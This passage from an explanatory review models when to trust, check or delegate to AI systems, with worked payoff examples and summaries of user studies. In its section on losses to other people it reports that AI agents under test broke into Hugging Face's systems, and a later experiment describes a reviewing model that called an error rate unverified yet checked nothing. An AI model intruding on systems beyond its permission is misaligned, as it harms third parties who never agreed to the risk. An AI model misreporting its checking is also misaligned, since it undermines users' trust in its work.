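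The outside option explains some of this. Participants who distrusted the robot but followed it anyway thought bad guidance was better than none. Someone who expects to wander until the bonus is gone loses little by following a poor guide, so her threshold is low. But the outside option doesn't explain why the emergency made such a difference, since people without a guide would have been just as lost in either version. Wagner and colleagues suggest that people judge different types of loss differently. The participants seem to have cared more about the survival of a simulated character than about a dollar.

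The results were very different in a real building. An experimenter secretly controlled a robot that led each participant to a meeting room, either directly or after going round in circles in another room. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off the fire alarm. When the participants came out, the robot pointed them away from the door they had come in by, contradicting an emergency exit sign. Of the 29 people who had seen it make a mistake, 27 followed it or stood by it, as did all 13 who hadn't.

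The framework predicted that people who had seen the robot fail would find the risk too high. Wagner and colleagues count the result as conflicting evidence, but they aren't sure the situation met their conditions. Many participants hadn't noticed the exit sign, so they may not have realised they had a choice, and some didn't feel they were in danger. If so, the matrix included a row for refusing the robot's advice when participants didn't know they could refuse. This explanation could reconcile the framework with the result, but it would make the framework harder to test, because researchers would have to establish what options each person thought she had.

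The robot can also be the trustor. In a small demonstration, a robot could invest up to four chips in each round with a human partner, who received three times the investment and decided how much to give back. The experimenter played all ten partners, following a script and wearing different costumes. In one round, a partner dressed as a firefighter returned everything, which put his own earnings at risk. A robot using the framework identified this as an act of trust and invested more, after which each side earned six chips a round. Without the framework, the robot's earnings settled at four chips a round and the human's at two. The demonstration shows that a robot can run the framework's test for trust, but the partners were scripted, so it doesn't show how well the test works with people.

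### Measuring vulnerability and commitment

Refusing to trust has had the same value so far whether or not the trustee would have succeeded. Razin and Feigh (2021), in *Committing to interdependence*, drop this assumption because people who find out what would have happened may feel regret or satisfaction. They give an example of a driver who can trust a self-driving car or drive it herself:

| | The car is reliable | The car is unreliable |
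|---|---|---|
| She trusts it | 50 | −100 |
| She drives herself | −50 | 30 |

The −50 represents having an accident while driving and regretting that she didn't let the car drive. The 30 represents her satisfaction at having refused a car that turns out not to work.

Coleman's rule needs only a small change to handle this. The gain from trusting a reliable car is now 50 − (−50) = 100, and the loss from trusting an unreliable one is 30 − (−100) = 130. Her threshold is 130/230, or about 0.57. The threshold falls if she expects to regret refusing and rises if she expects to be pleased that she refused.

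Razin and Feigh derive further measures from the same four numbers, using a branch of social psychology called interdependence theory. Partner control measures the trustor's vulnerability. It is the average difference that the trustee's reliability makes to the trustor's payoff. The column averages are 0 for a reliable car and −35 for an unreliable one, so partner control is 35. Commitment is the average difference that her own choice makes. The row averages are −25 for trusting and −10 for driving herself, so her commitment is −15. Razin and Feigh divide both measures by the largest payoff, ignoring its sign, which gives 0.35 and −0.15.

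They combine the two in a trust index that they adapted from Gottman, a psychologist who studied couples:

trust index = 1/2 + commitment / (2 × partner control)

For the car, this index is about 0.29. If the trustee has a 50% chance of being reliable, trusting and refusing are equally good at an index of 0.5, and refusing is better at a lower index.

If refusing is worth the same either way, the index equals G/(L + G), which is 1 minus Coleman's threshold. The index is 0.10 for the original tax system. This matters for interpreting the first of Razin and Feigh's two studies, because refusing had a single value in all the games they used.

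The games came from a competition to predict how people play, in which 116 students played 240 games in changing pairs. Razin and Feigh kept the 106 games that met the payoff conditions for trust, using 47 to fit their statistical models and 59 to test them. Standard game theory assumes that the trustor works out which choice gives the trustee the highest payoff and responds accordingly. Predictions based on this assumption accounted for about 75% of the variation in how often people trusted. Models that used the interdependence measures did better, and the two most useful predictors were the trust index and the trustee's own incentive to keep trust.

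Razin and Feigh take this as evidence against explanations based on strict rationality. But the trustee's incentive is a clue to how likely he is to keep trust, and in these games the trust index is the threshold in another form. People seem to have responded to both sides of Coleman's rule, even if they didn't follow it exactly. They also generally leaned towards trust in a way the payoffs didn't explain.

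In the second study, sixty people each read eight scenarios with a table of payoffs, half about trusting a person and half about trusting a machine. The choices included whether to let a stranger watch their luggage and whether to follow a robot out of a fire. Standard game theory accounted for about 56% of the variation in their choices. Statistical models that used only the interdependence measures matched up to 92% of the choices in one case and 100% in another. The results for people and machines were very similar.

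Those percentages measure how well the models fitted choices they had already been given. A flexible enough model can do this by memorising the data, and the errors were much larger when Razin and Feigh tested the models on new choices. The interdependence measures still predicted choices better than most of the game-theoretic strategies, which did little better than chance. Most participants said they paid more attention to the payoff table than to the story, and someone who mostly reads the numbers has little reason to treat a robot differently from a stranger. The similarity between people and machines is therefore less surprising than it looks.

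### Two other ways of weighing a loss

*A Model of Trust* (2022), published in the journal *Games*, proposes a "vulnerability model" for the investment game. An investor starts with 10 units and can hand some or all of them to a trustee. The amount triples, and the trustee returns as much of it as he likes. In this model, the investor treats whatever she hands over as an immediate loss and sets it against what she expects to get back:

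utility = 10 − (1 − τ) × investment + τ × expected return

The number τ (tau) lies between 0 and 1 and represents her willingness to be vulnerable. If τ is 0.5, she gives losses and returns equal weight, and the investment with the highest utility also has the highest expected payoff.

Suppose she expects the trustee to return 40% of what he receives. If she invests all 10 units, she expects 12 back, a gain of 2. With τ at 0.5, investing has a utility of 10 − 5 + 6 = 11 and keeping the money has a utility of 10, so she leans towards investing. With τ at 0.4, investing has a utility of only 10 − 6 + 4.8 = 8.8, so she leans towards keeping her money even though she expects to profit from trusting.

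An investor can also trust too much. If she expects only 25% back, investing everything loses 2.5 units on average. But with τ at 0.6, the utility of investing everything is 10 − 4 + 4.5 = 10.5, so she still prefers to invest. In the model, she also revises her expectations after each round. In a simulation where the trustee suddenly stopped returning anything, an investor with a τ of 0.4 cut her investments more sharply than one with a τ of 0.6. People in earlier experiments differed in similar ways when their trust was broken, but a simulation can show only that the model can produce such behaviour.

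The vulnerability model is therefore closely related to expected utility. An investor with a τ of 0.4 acts as though each unit she hands over were worth 1.5 units she gets back.

Marsh departs further from it. He wanted to give software agents a way to decide whether to cooperate, and he scored utility and general trust from −1 to 1 and importance from 0 to 1. An agent's trust in another agent in a particular situation is

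utility × importance × general trust

The agent cooperates if this is above a cooperation threshold, which is

perceived risk / (perceived competence + general trust) × importance

The threshold rises with the risk and falls as the other agent seems more competent and trustworthy. The job's importance multiplies both sides of the comparison, so it cancels out. Unless the importance is zero, an agent makes the same decision about a trivial job as about a vital one with the same utility and risk.

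A reliable partner can also fail Marsh's test in a way that is impossible under expected utility. Suppose the utility of cooperating is 0.4, the risk is 0.9, the importance is 1, the partner's competence is 1, and the agent's general trust in the partner is just below 1. The situational trust is then just under 0.4, but the threshold is about 0.45, so the agent refuses to cooperate. Under Coleman's rule, a trustee who is certain to succeed is always worth trusting if there is anything to gain, because the potential loss is multiplied by a probability of zero. In Marsh's formula, the risk depends on the situation and doesn't shrink as the partner becomes more reliable.

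Negative values cause a worse problem. If general trust is −0.5 and competence is 0.2, the denominator is −0.3. With a risk of 0.4 and an importance of 1, the threshold is about −1.33. If the utility is 0.5, trust in the situation is −0.25. This is above the threshold, so the agent cooperates with someone it distrusts. Marsh recognised a similar problem in his formula for situational trust, where multiplying a negative utility by a negative trust gives a positive result. He wrote that "we would prefer to be obviously wrong rather than imprecise", and meant the formalism as a starting point for others to revise.

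### Losses to other people

A trustor's decision can also harm people who had no part in it. Suppose a faulty return from the original tax system would cost one of the shop owner's suppliers 1,000. If she counted his loss as her own, L would rise to 4,600 and her threshold from 0.90 to 0.92. If she ignored it, she would accept a system that is right 91% of the time, and the supplier would bear a risk he had never agreed to.

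Companies that run AI systems can impose such risks on a much larger scale. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR, which evaluates AI systems, published an investigation of the agents' behaviour in August. Hugging Face hadn't decided to trust those agents, so an expected utility calculation made beforehand would have included its losses only if OpenAI had counted them.

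## Trusting and checking

As a third option, the shop owner could let the AI system prepare the return, then check it herself before it goes to the tax office. This is *verification*: spending time or money to check the trustee's work before its errors do harm.

Suppose the time and trouble of a check reduces her utility by 60, and the check catches 80% of faulty returns. If she catches one, she throws it away and does the return herself, which is worth 600 to her as before.

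### Three zones of reliability

If the system gets the return right, she ends up with 1,000 − 60 = 940. If it gets the return wrong, she has an 80% chance of catching the fault and ending up with 540, and a 20% chance of missing it and ending up with −3,060. That averages out at −180. With p as the probability that the system is right, delegating and checking is therefore worth

940p − 180(1 − p) = 1,120p − 180

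This is more than 600 when p is above about 0.70. Filing without a check is worth 4,000p − 3,000, which is more than the checked option is worth only when p is above about 0.98.

| Chance that the system is right | Do it herself | Delegate and check | Delegate unchecked | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 600 | 548 | −400 | Do it herself |
| 0.85 | 600 | 772 | 400 | Delegate and check |
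| 0.95 | 600 | 884 | 800 | Delegate and check |
| 0.99 | 600 | 929 | 960 | Delegate unchecked |

The 85% system still isn't worth using unchecked, but she gains 172 if she checks its work. The 95% system was already worth trusting, and checking it gains her another 84. She should check both systems, so her old threshold of 0.90 no longer marks a change in what she should do.

The general formulas show what moves the two boundaries. Let k be the cost of a check and r the share of errors it catches. Every caught error saves her the loss L, because she gets her outside option instead of a penalty. Checking beats filing unchecked when

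(1 − p) × r × L > k

With her numbers, checking is worthwhile only if the system is wrong more than 60/2,880 of the time, or about 2.1%. Her gain G from a correct return isn't part of this threshold, so it doesn't affect when she can stop checking.

It does affect when she should start delegating. A check shrinks her loss from L to (1 − r)L, or from 3,600 to 720, and adds k whatever happens. Delegating and checking therefore beats doing the work herself when

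p > ((1 − r)L + k) / ((1 − r)L + G)

which is 780/1,120, or about 0.70.

A careless check is worth much less. If she caught only 40% of errors for the same 60, she should check only systems that are right between about 87% and 96% of the time. A check that catches 80% of errors is worth most at a reliability of 0.90, where she would otherwise be indifferent between filing unchecked and doing the work herself. Even there it adds only 288 before she pays for it, so she should never buy it for more than that.

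She might also reject a correct return by mistake and lose the gain of 400. If she did this with one correct return in twenty, the advantage of checking the 95% system would fall from 84 to 65.

### When the worker checks and the institution pays

The shop owner puts in the effort of checking and bears the loss from any error she misses. An employee who uses AI at work usually puts in most of the effort but bears only part of the loss. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this situation.

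A worker chooses d, the probability of handing a task to the AI, and s, the effort to put into checking what comes back. Both lie between 0 and 1. The worker succeeds at the task with probability p_w and the AI with probability p_a. The error-detection function φ(s) gives the chance of catching an AI error. It is zero without effort and rises with effort, but each extra bit of effort adds less than the last. A worker who catches an error redoes the task by hand. The overall chance of success is then

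P = (1 − d)p_w + d × p_a + d(1 − p_a) × φ(s) × p_w

The three terms stand for success by hand, success by the AI, and success after catching the AI's mistake. The cost to the worker has the same structure:

cost = (1 − d)C_w + d[C_a + C_v(s) + (1 − p_a) × φ(s) × C_w]

Here C_w is the cost of doing the task by hand, C_a the cost of running the AI and C_v(s) the cost of checking. The worker gets a benefit b_W from success and a loss ℓ_W from failure, and the institution has its own benefit b_I and loss ℓ_I. The institution also bears a fraction ξ (xi) of the worker's cost, for example by paying more for a heavier workload:

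worker's utility = b_W × P − ℓ_W × (1 − P) − cost

institution's utility = b_I × P − ℓ_I × (1 − P) − ξ × cost

The worker picks d and s to maximise the worker's utility, and the institution lives with the result.

In their main example, Huang and colleagues set the benefit and loss at 8 and 6 for the worker and 14 and 12 for the institution, and set ξ at 0.3. The worker is right 75% of the time and the AI 65%, and the AI costs nothing to run. Checking costs s, and the detection function is φ(s) = 1 − 1/(1 + 2αs), where α is the worker's skill at checking. Doing the task by hand costs 5(1 − β), where β is the worker's efficiency. Both α and β range from 0 to 1.

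Delegating without a check is worth 0.65 × 8 − 0.35 × 6 = 3.1 to any worker. Doing the task by hand is worth 4.5 minus its cost. So workers who are poor at checking will delegate without checking when manual work costs them more than 1.4, even though the AI is less accurate than they are.

Here is what the example implies for five workers:

| Cost of working by hand | Checking skill α | Worker's best choice | Institution's utility without AI | Institution's utility with AI |
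|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.10 | Work by hand | 7.11 | 7.11 |
| 1.5 | 0.10 | Delegate unchecked | 7.05 | 4.90 |
| 1.5 | 1.00 | Delegate and check | 7.05 | 8.68 |
| 1.0 | 0.36 | Delegate and check | 7.20 | 7.05 |
| 4.0 | 1.00 | Delegate and check | 6.30 | 8.13 |

The workers in the top two rows are almost the same, but one does everything by hand and the other delegates everything. When the worker in the second row delegates, the worker gains 0.1 and the institution loses 2.15. For any given checking effort, the worker's utility is linear in d, so the best choice is to delegate everything or nothing, rather than an amount in between.

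A small increase in checking skill can also make checking effort jump. At a manual cost of 1.0, a worker with a checking skill just below 0.35 works by hand, while a slightly more skilled worker delegates everything and puts about 0.75 of the maximum effort into checking. The more skilled worker is better off but the institution is slightly worse off, because the worker is good enough at checking to find delegation attractive but still misses too many errors. When Huang and colleagues added a small penalty that grows with the square of d, some workers delegated only part of the time and the jump became smoother, but the pattern of gains and losses remained.

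Suppose, as in the paper, that the institution considers a worker qualified if the worker's output is worth at least 6.4 to it. With AI, the slow but careful worker in the last row becomes qualified, and the quick but careless one in the second row stops being qualified.

A more accurate AI can make this worse. If its accuracy rose from 65% to 70%, the worker in the top row would get 3.8 from unchecked delegation and would stop working by hand. The institution's utility would then fall from 7.11 to 6.20. In the second row, where the worker was already delegating, the institution's utility would rise from 4.90 to 6.20.

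These workers judge the AI's quality correctly and put in as much effort as is worthwhile to them, but the institution is harmed because its stakes differ from theirs. A success instead of a failure is worth 26 to the institution and 14 to the worker, while the institution bears only 30% of the effort. If both had the same benefits, losses and costs, the worker's best choice would also be the institution's, and access to AI could never make the institution worse off. The harm is greater when workers overrate the AI.

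Huang and colleagues chose these illustrative numbers to make the jumps visible. They also fitted the model to records of one clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts on all 14 possible findings in 44.7% of cases. With the AI's output available, the clinician matched them in 39.5% of cases and took about a third less time per case. This looks like the trade the model describes, but the difference in accuracy is only two cases. The fit also assumes that a clinician who can see the AI's answer has delegated the case to it, which a radiologist might dispute. Huang and colleagues present the exercise as a way to estimate parameters from data and do not claim that it confirms the model.

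### Paying to see how the trustee works

An institution that could observe its workers checking could pay them for it. In the model, this reward leads more workers to check and fewer to delegate blindly. But observation also takes resources, so a trustor has to decide whether it is worthwhile.

In *Trust Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (2011), Burnett, Norman and Sycara studied this decision for software agents that hire one another. A check like the shop owner's catches a bad result but doesn't change the trustee's reliability. Monitoring, in their sense, reveals how much effort the trustee made, so the trustor can pay for effort and make a good result more likely.

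In the simulation, a success is worth 12 to the trustor and a failure −1, and monitoring costs 2. A trustee needs a payment of 3 to make a high effort. One type of trustee succeeds about three quarters of the time with high effort and about one quarter with low effort. If the trustor pays 3 without monitoring and the trustee makes a low effort, the trustor loses roughly 0.7 per task. If the trustor pays another 2 to monitor and the trustee makes a high effort, the trustor gains roughly 3.7, so monitoring can make it well worth hiring a trustee that otherwise wouldn't be worth hiring.

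The trustor also learns from monitoring. Burnett and colleagues estimate how much one more observation could improve a later decision, and their agents skip monitoring if it would lower their utility by more than that. In a simulated society of 40 trustors and 500 trustees, trustors who could monitor earned about 2.4 per interaction by the end of the run, while those who only delegated averaged 1.8. Trustors monitored most early on, when they knew little about their partners, but they never stopped, because new agents kept replacing those who left.

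### The time an over-trusting user seems to save

A shop owner who overrates her tax system will skip checks she ought to make, and for a while this will look efficient. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, calculates what such a user loses.

The calculation is in minutes. An AI system produces a draft, and the user searches it for an error. If there is one, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ (kappa) is the average time it takes to find. An error she finds takes some minutes to repair, and one she misses takes up many more later, for her or somebody else. She keeps checking as long as another minute of checking is expected to save more than a minute of later work.

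In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, a repair takes 10 and a missed error wastes 600. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than 5/(600 − 10), or about 0.85%, of drafts are faulty. This is a threshold like the shop owner's 2.1%, except that the user can now decide both whether to check and for how long.

A user who knows the AI's error rate keeps checking until only 0.85% of drafts would still contain an error. She stops at that figure whether the AI gets 10% or 30% of drafts wrong. A better AI therefore saves her time but doesn't make her finished work more accurate, until it is so good that she can stop checking altogether.

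Now suppose the AI is wrong in 20% of drafts and she believes it is wrong in 2%. She checks each draft for about 4 minutes when she should spend about 16. Since she also finds fewer errors to repair, she appears to save about 12 minutes per draft by the clock. But the share of drafts that go out with an error rises from 0.85% to 8.5%. Each of those errors loses her 600 minutes, so the extra errors add about 46 minutes per draft, for an average net loss of 33.5 minutes.

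In general, a user who thinks the AI makes m times fewer errors than it really does loses

κ(m − 1 − ln m)

minutes per draft, provided the AI is bad enough that she still does some checking. With m = 10 this is 5 × (10 − 1 − 2.3), or the 33.5 minutes above. If she makes the opposite mistake and thinks the AI is ten times worse than it is, m is 0.1 and she loses only about 7 minutes. The mistakes are so unequal because a minute of needless checking wastes at most a minute, while each minute of necessary checking that she skips lets through more errors than the one before.

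The formula depends on the assumed search curve and on each draft having at most one important error. With other curves the amounts change, but over-trust never makes the user slower or the work better.

A user could avoid the loss by finding out the AI's true error rate. But to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.85%, she would need to see 352 carefully audited drafts in a row, all correct. For the shop owner's boundary of 2.1%, the same calculation gives 143 correct returns. The shop owner files one a year, so she would have to rely on somebody else's records.

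Lijo finds a similar pattern in an experiment that Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran with management consultants. On a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly, consultants working alone took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. Those who had GPT-4 and some guidance on using it took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. They saved 11.5 minutes but were wrong 24.5 percentage points more often, so using the AI saved time overall only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to correct. The consultants may have trusted the AI too much, or they may have judged it correctly and thought an exercise wasn't worth much checking. Lijo says the published data aren't enough to separate these explanations.

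Lijo could separate them by using AI models as the users. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed short briefs containing nine financial figures each. Its instructions set the time needed to look up a figure at 3 minutes and the time lost to an undetected error at 600, so a full check saved time on average if more than 4.5% of briefs were faulty. When the reviewer received the true error rate, it usually checked nothing at 2%, checked everything in about half of its reviews at 5%, and always checked everything at 10% or more. It hardly ever checked only some of the figures, although the model of gradual searching implies that it should.

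In another condition, 30% of drafts were faulty but the reviewing model's instructions gave the rate as 3%. The model looked up about seven fewer figures per brief than when it was given the true rate, and 22.5% of briefs went out with a wrong number, compared with none before. Under the time values in its instructions, the skipped lookups saved 21 minutes per brief, but the errors lost 135 minutes. Adding an instruction to treat the claimed error rate as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model wrote that the rate was unverified and then checked nothing.

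The instructions stated the costs, so the experiment mostly shows that the reviewer could do the arithmetic and act on the result. It involved one model on one type of task, and Lijo draws no conclusions about people from it.

### When to stop an agent and look

Many AI agents now carry out long tasks in steps, such as filling an online shopping basket from a list. A user who checks only at the end may find that a mistake in the second step has spoiled everything after it. If she approves every step, the agent saves her little effort.

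Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, began by watching eight people supervise real agents. Faced with a bad result, people usually went back to the start, looked through the steps until they found the first mistake, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the rest. The researchers turned this routine into a formula for the expected time from the last step the user has approved to the end of the task. For each possible place to stop next, it adds up:

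- the time to confirm that the work so far is right
- if it is right, the expected time for the rest of the task
- if it is wrong, the time to find the first mistake, correct it, redo the spoiled steps and then finish, averaged over all the places where the mistake could be

A program works backwards from the last step to find the stopping points that give the lowest total time. In one example, a task has five steps with success rates of 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%, and confirming, inspecting or redoing a step takes one unit of time. Once the user has approved the first step, the program schedules further checks after the second and third steps, then lets the agent run to the end.

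Zhou and colleagues tested these stopping points with 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Each participant did every kind of task both with intermediate stops and with a single check at the end. The stops cut the average time from 265 seconds to 229 (13.5%), and 81% of participants preferred them.

The benefit depended on when the mistake occurred. Stops cut the time by about 29% when the mistake came early and by 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. The researchers planted a mistake in six of each person's seven trials, so the average saving would be smaller with an agent that often gets everything right. They had set the agent's success rate per step between 87.5% and 93%. At that rate, it would complete only about a third of such tasks without an error, and a more reliable agent would need fewer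 stops.

This model counts only time and assumes the agent can redo anything it gets wrong. That is reasonable for a shopping basket, but not for an email sent to the wrong person or a tax return already filed. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding losses other than time to the formula and requiring a check before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent is. Some of their participants likewise wanted more stops for planning a trip than for buying groceries.

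### Whether people weigh the cost of checking

If people respond to effort and stakes as these models assume, they should check more when checking gets easier or a right answer is worth more. Many researchers had doubted this, because people often accepted wrong AI advice even when it came with an explanation that could have exposed the error. They attributed the mistakes to mental shortcuts or to the trust that any explanation inspires. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) suspected that the explanations hadn't saved people enough work. For example, checking a written argument about a passage can take as long as reading the passage.

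They tested this in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits from a maze was the true one, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. In pilot studies, people working alone were right about as often. Participants first practised with the AI and were told whether their answers were right, but got no feedback in the main part. The researchers counted how often people accepted the AI's wrong suggestions, which they called overreliance.

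The first study, with 340 people, varied the size of the maze and whether the AI highlighted its path. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted path went through a wall, so people could catch the error by following the path. Without highlights, people accepted more wrong suggestions in medium mazes than in easy ones, as expected if people check less when checking is harder. Highlights made no clear difference in easy and medium mazes but reduced overreliance in the hardest ones, which were 50 squares wide. The researchers had also expected an effect in medium mazes, so the results only partly support their account.

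The next two studies varied how hard the explanation was to use. Some people got the path as a list of written directions ("left, up, right"), which they had to trace through the maze themselves. Easier explanations reduced overreliance more. In a fourth study, with 114 people, participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the payment for correct answers was higher. In the last study, 76 participants put a higher money value on explanations that were easy to follow and on explanations for harder mazes.

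People's choices moved in the direction the models predict when the effort of checking or the reward for accuracy changed. The studies don't show that people checked the right amount. They also used an unusually helpful kind of explanation. Anyone who follows a highlighted path can see whether it reaches the exit, but an AI system's explanation of a medical diagnosis rarely settles whether the diagnosis is right.

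In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) review research on people who use chatbots and similar tools for tasks such as choosing a product or finding medical information. The results mostly fit the idea that the effort of checking an answer affects whether people rely on it. Links to sources, which make an answer easier to check, tend to reduce reliance on wrong answers. Explanations without sources can increase reliance on right and wrong answers alike, perhaps because they make an answer feel complete.

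If a list of sources cut the cost of the shop owner's check from 60 to 20, she should check any system that is right between about 66% and 99% of the time. A general warning that the system can make mistakes doesn't change that cost, and it tells her little she didn't already know. In one study that Blanchard and colleagues review, such a warning didn't affect whether medical students took ChatGPT's advice on diagnoses. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail seem more promising, since they show people what to check.

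Most of this evidence is indirect. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish between being sceptical of an answer, checking it and relying on it. All 18 studies they summarise measured reliance, but only six measured checking and two measured scepticism. The maze experiments measured only reliance, so a drop in accepted errors might mean that people checked the AI's path or that they ignored it and solved the maze themselves. None of the 18 studies compared riskier and safer topics within the same experiment, so it is unclear whether people check an AI's advice more carefully when it concerns, say, a drug dose rather than a restaurant.

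## Why trustors with the same facts decide differently

Two shop owners can agree that the tax system gets 95% of returns right and still decide differently about whether to rely on it. They may want different things, a penalty may hurt one of them more because she has less money, or one may be less willing to take chances. Better information about the system's reliability wouldn't make them agree, because none of these differences comes from a mistake about the system.

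### Different stakes and priorities

The same error can be a loss to one party and a gain to another. Jacovi and colleagues point out that a credit-scoring model puts the applicant at risk as well as the loan officer, since the bank may refuse the applicant a loan he deserves or charge him too much for it. Suppose the model overstates the risk of lending someone 10,000 for a year, so the bank charges him 12% interest instead of 8%. If he repays the loan, he pays the bank 400 more than he would have without the error.

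Suppose that, out of 100 borrowers who all repay, the model leads the bank to overcharge eight and undercharge two. Only the undercharges hurt the bank and only the overcharges hurt borrowers, so the model succeeds 98% of the time for the bank and 92% of the time for borrowers. The two sides can agree on every fact about the model but still rely on it to keep different contracts.

People on the same side can also have different priorities. In *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bhat, Shi and colleagues (2023) studied this with a computer game in which a soldier searches a town for gunmen. At each site, a drone estimates the chance that a gunman is inside, and a software adviser recommends either going straight in or sending an armoured robot first. Deploying the robot takes about 15 seconds, but a soldier who meets a gunman without it loses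 5 points of health.

What the player should do depends on how much health matters to her compared with time. Let w be the weight she puts on health and 1 − w the weight she puts on time. In a simulation of the same task, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, set the cost of an injury and the cost of a deployment both at 10. Sending the armoured robot is then better when

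w × 10 × (chance of a gunman) > (1 − w) × 10

which means when the chance is above (1 − w)/w. A player with a w of 0.8 should send it whenever the chance is above 25%, and a player with a w of 0.6 only when it is above about 67%. At a site with a 50% chance they should do opposite things, though both believe the drone.

### Robots that learn what a person wants

The adviser in the game can estimate w by watching the player. It starts with a range of possible weights and, after each choice, raises the probability of those that would have made the choice likely. This is a form of *inverse reinforcement learning*. The adviser also allows for the possibility that the player was just following its advice, so a choice to follow it reveals less about w when the player trusts the adviser a lot.

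Bhat, Shi and colleagues had 54 students play three missions each, with a different adviser in each mission. One adviser assumed that the player shared its fixed weights. Another learned the player's weights but kept using its own to make recommendations. The third adopted the player's weights as it learned them. For 30 of the students, the advisers started with a good guess about the weights, drawn from people who had played the game before. For the other 24, they started with no information.

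| Adviser | Trust, good first guess | Performance, good first guess | Trust, no first guess | Performance, no first guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't learn | 0.73 | 61.5 | 0.42 | 45.9 |
| Learns but doesn't adapt | 0.71 | 60.3 | 0.45 | 49.1 |
| Learns and adapts | 0.72 | 55.8 | 0.65 | 51.6 |

Trust is the average of players' ratings after each of the 40 sites. Performance combines their remaining health and time according to the priorities they stated beforehand. When the advisers started without a good guess, players trusted the adaptive one much more than the others and followed it at about 36 sites, compared with 28 or 29 for the others. No difference in performance was statistically significant.

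The adaptive adviser therefore gained more trust without clearly improving results, even when the researchers judged results by the players' own priorities. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues suggest that this was because players usually had enough information to decide for themselves. The adviser mostly recommended what they would have done anyway. The extra trust was well founded if players trusted the adviser to respect their priorities, but the experiment gives little support for trusting it to help them do better. *Trust in Autonomous Human--Robot Collaboration* (2026) reports a similar pattern in exploratory correlations, with the trust of 29 participants seeming to follow the quality and tone of their interaction with a robot more than their success at the task.

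When the adviser's first guess was good, adapting didn't help. Players said they were less willing to rely on the adaptive adviser than on the one that didn't learn (3.70 against 4.34 on a seven-point scale), perhaps because its changes made it harder to predict. *Formulating Reinforcement Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration through Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar result. Users under heavy load rated a fine-tuned assistant lower than a version without the fine-tuning on how smoothly it worked with them.

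The good guess at the players' weights was easy to make because they were all students at one university, and most people in this game care more about health than time. A typical set of weights would fit fewer people in a more varied group. The game also had only two goals and two actions, which makes learning someone's priorities much easier than it would be in an application such as a personal assistant.

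In the simulation, players lost much more trust in an adviser whose weights differed from theirs when 70% of sites held a threat than when 30% did. Even when the weights matched perfectly, trust was generally low if both player and adviser were extremely cautious, because the player judged each recommendation by what turned up at that site. Sending an armoured robot into a house that proved empty looked like a waste of time, even to a player who would have made the same choice.

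### How much a loss hurts

A penalty of 3,000 is a nuisance to someone with savings of 100,000 but nearly ruins someone with 3,500. Economists represent this by letting utility rise more slowly as wealth grows. A common choice is the logarithm, where every doubling of wealth adds the same utility, so going from 5,000 to 10,000 is as good as going from 50,000 to 100,000.

The payoffs in the tax example have been utilities until now. Suppose instead that they are sums of money, and that doing the return herself brings the shop owner a sure 600. If her wealth is W, her trust threshold is

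(ln(W + 600) − ln(W − 3,000)) / (ln(W + 1,000) − ln(W − 3,000))

The formula is the same as before, with the logarithm of the owner's final wealth as the utility. For an owner with 10,000, the numerator is 0.415 and the denominator is 0.452, so the threshold is about 0.92.

| Owner's wealth | Trust threshold | Value to her of using the 95% system instead of doing it herself |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.902 | +196 |
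| 10,000 | 0.918 | +154 |
| 4,000 | 0.948 | +13 |
| 3,500 | 0.958 | −68 |

The last column gives the certain amount of money that each owner would value as much as the gamble. The system pays each of the four owners 800 on average, but the owner with 3,500 values letting it file only as much as a sure 532. That is 68 less than she gets from doing the work herself, so she should refuse. The other three should use the system, though the owner with 4,000 has almost nothing to gain.

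*Risk aversion* is preferring a sure amount to a gamble with the same average payoff. All four owners are risk averse, but the penalty is such a small part of the richest owner's wealth that her risk aversion barely affects her threshold. All four follow the expected-utility rule. Their thresholds differ because losing the same 3,000 reduces their utility by different amounts. As an owner's wealth falls towards 3,000, her threshold approaches 1.

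### Loss aversion and attitudes to risk

A person may also dislike a loss more than she would like an equal gain, however much money she has. This is *loss aversion*, which is part of prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose. If the original shop owner gives losses double weight, her loss of 3,600 counts as 7,200, and her threshold rises from 0.90 to 7,200/7,600, or about 0.947.

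That calculation measures the loss relative to her outside option. If she measures it relative to the money she has now, a faulty return loses her 3,000, which counts double, as 6,000, and doing the work herself is a gain of 600. Her threshold is then 6,600/7,000, or about 0.943. The starting point didn't affect the threshold under Coleman's rule, but once losses weigh more than gains, someone describing the choice can move the threshold by changing what counts as a loss.

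Someone can also be cautious for reasons unrelated to how good or bad each outcome is. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), a report funded by OpenAI, describes two people choosing where to have dinner. Nate and Kate both value a fashionable restaurant more than twice as highly as a mediocre one. The fashionable one doesn't take reservations, and both think they have a 50% chance of getting in. Nate takes the chance, while Kate books a table at the mediocre one. An AI assistant could not predict their choices from their tastes and the odds alone.

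The economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices that makes it harder to argue that Kate must value certainty and that her utilities should include it. In the first, people choose between a certain $1 million and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most take the certain million. In the second, they choose between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, and most prefer the chance of $5 million.

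Let the utility of getting nothing be zero. Taking the certain million makes sense only if

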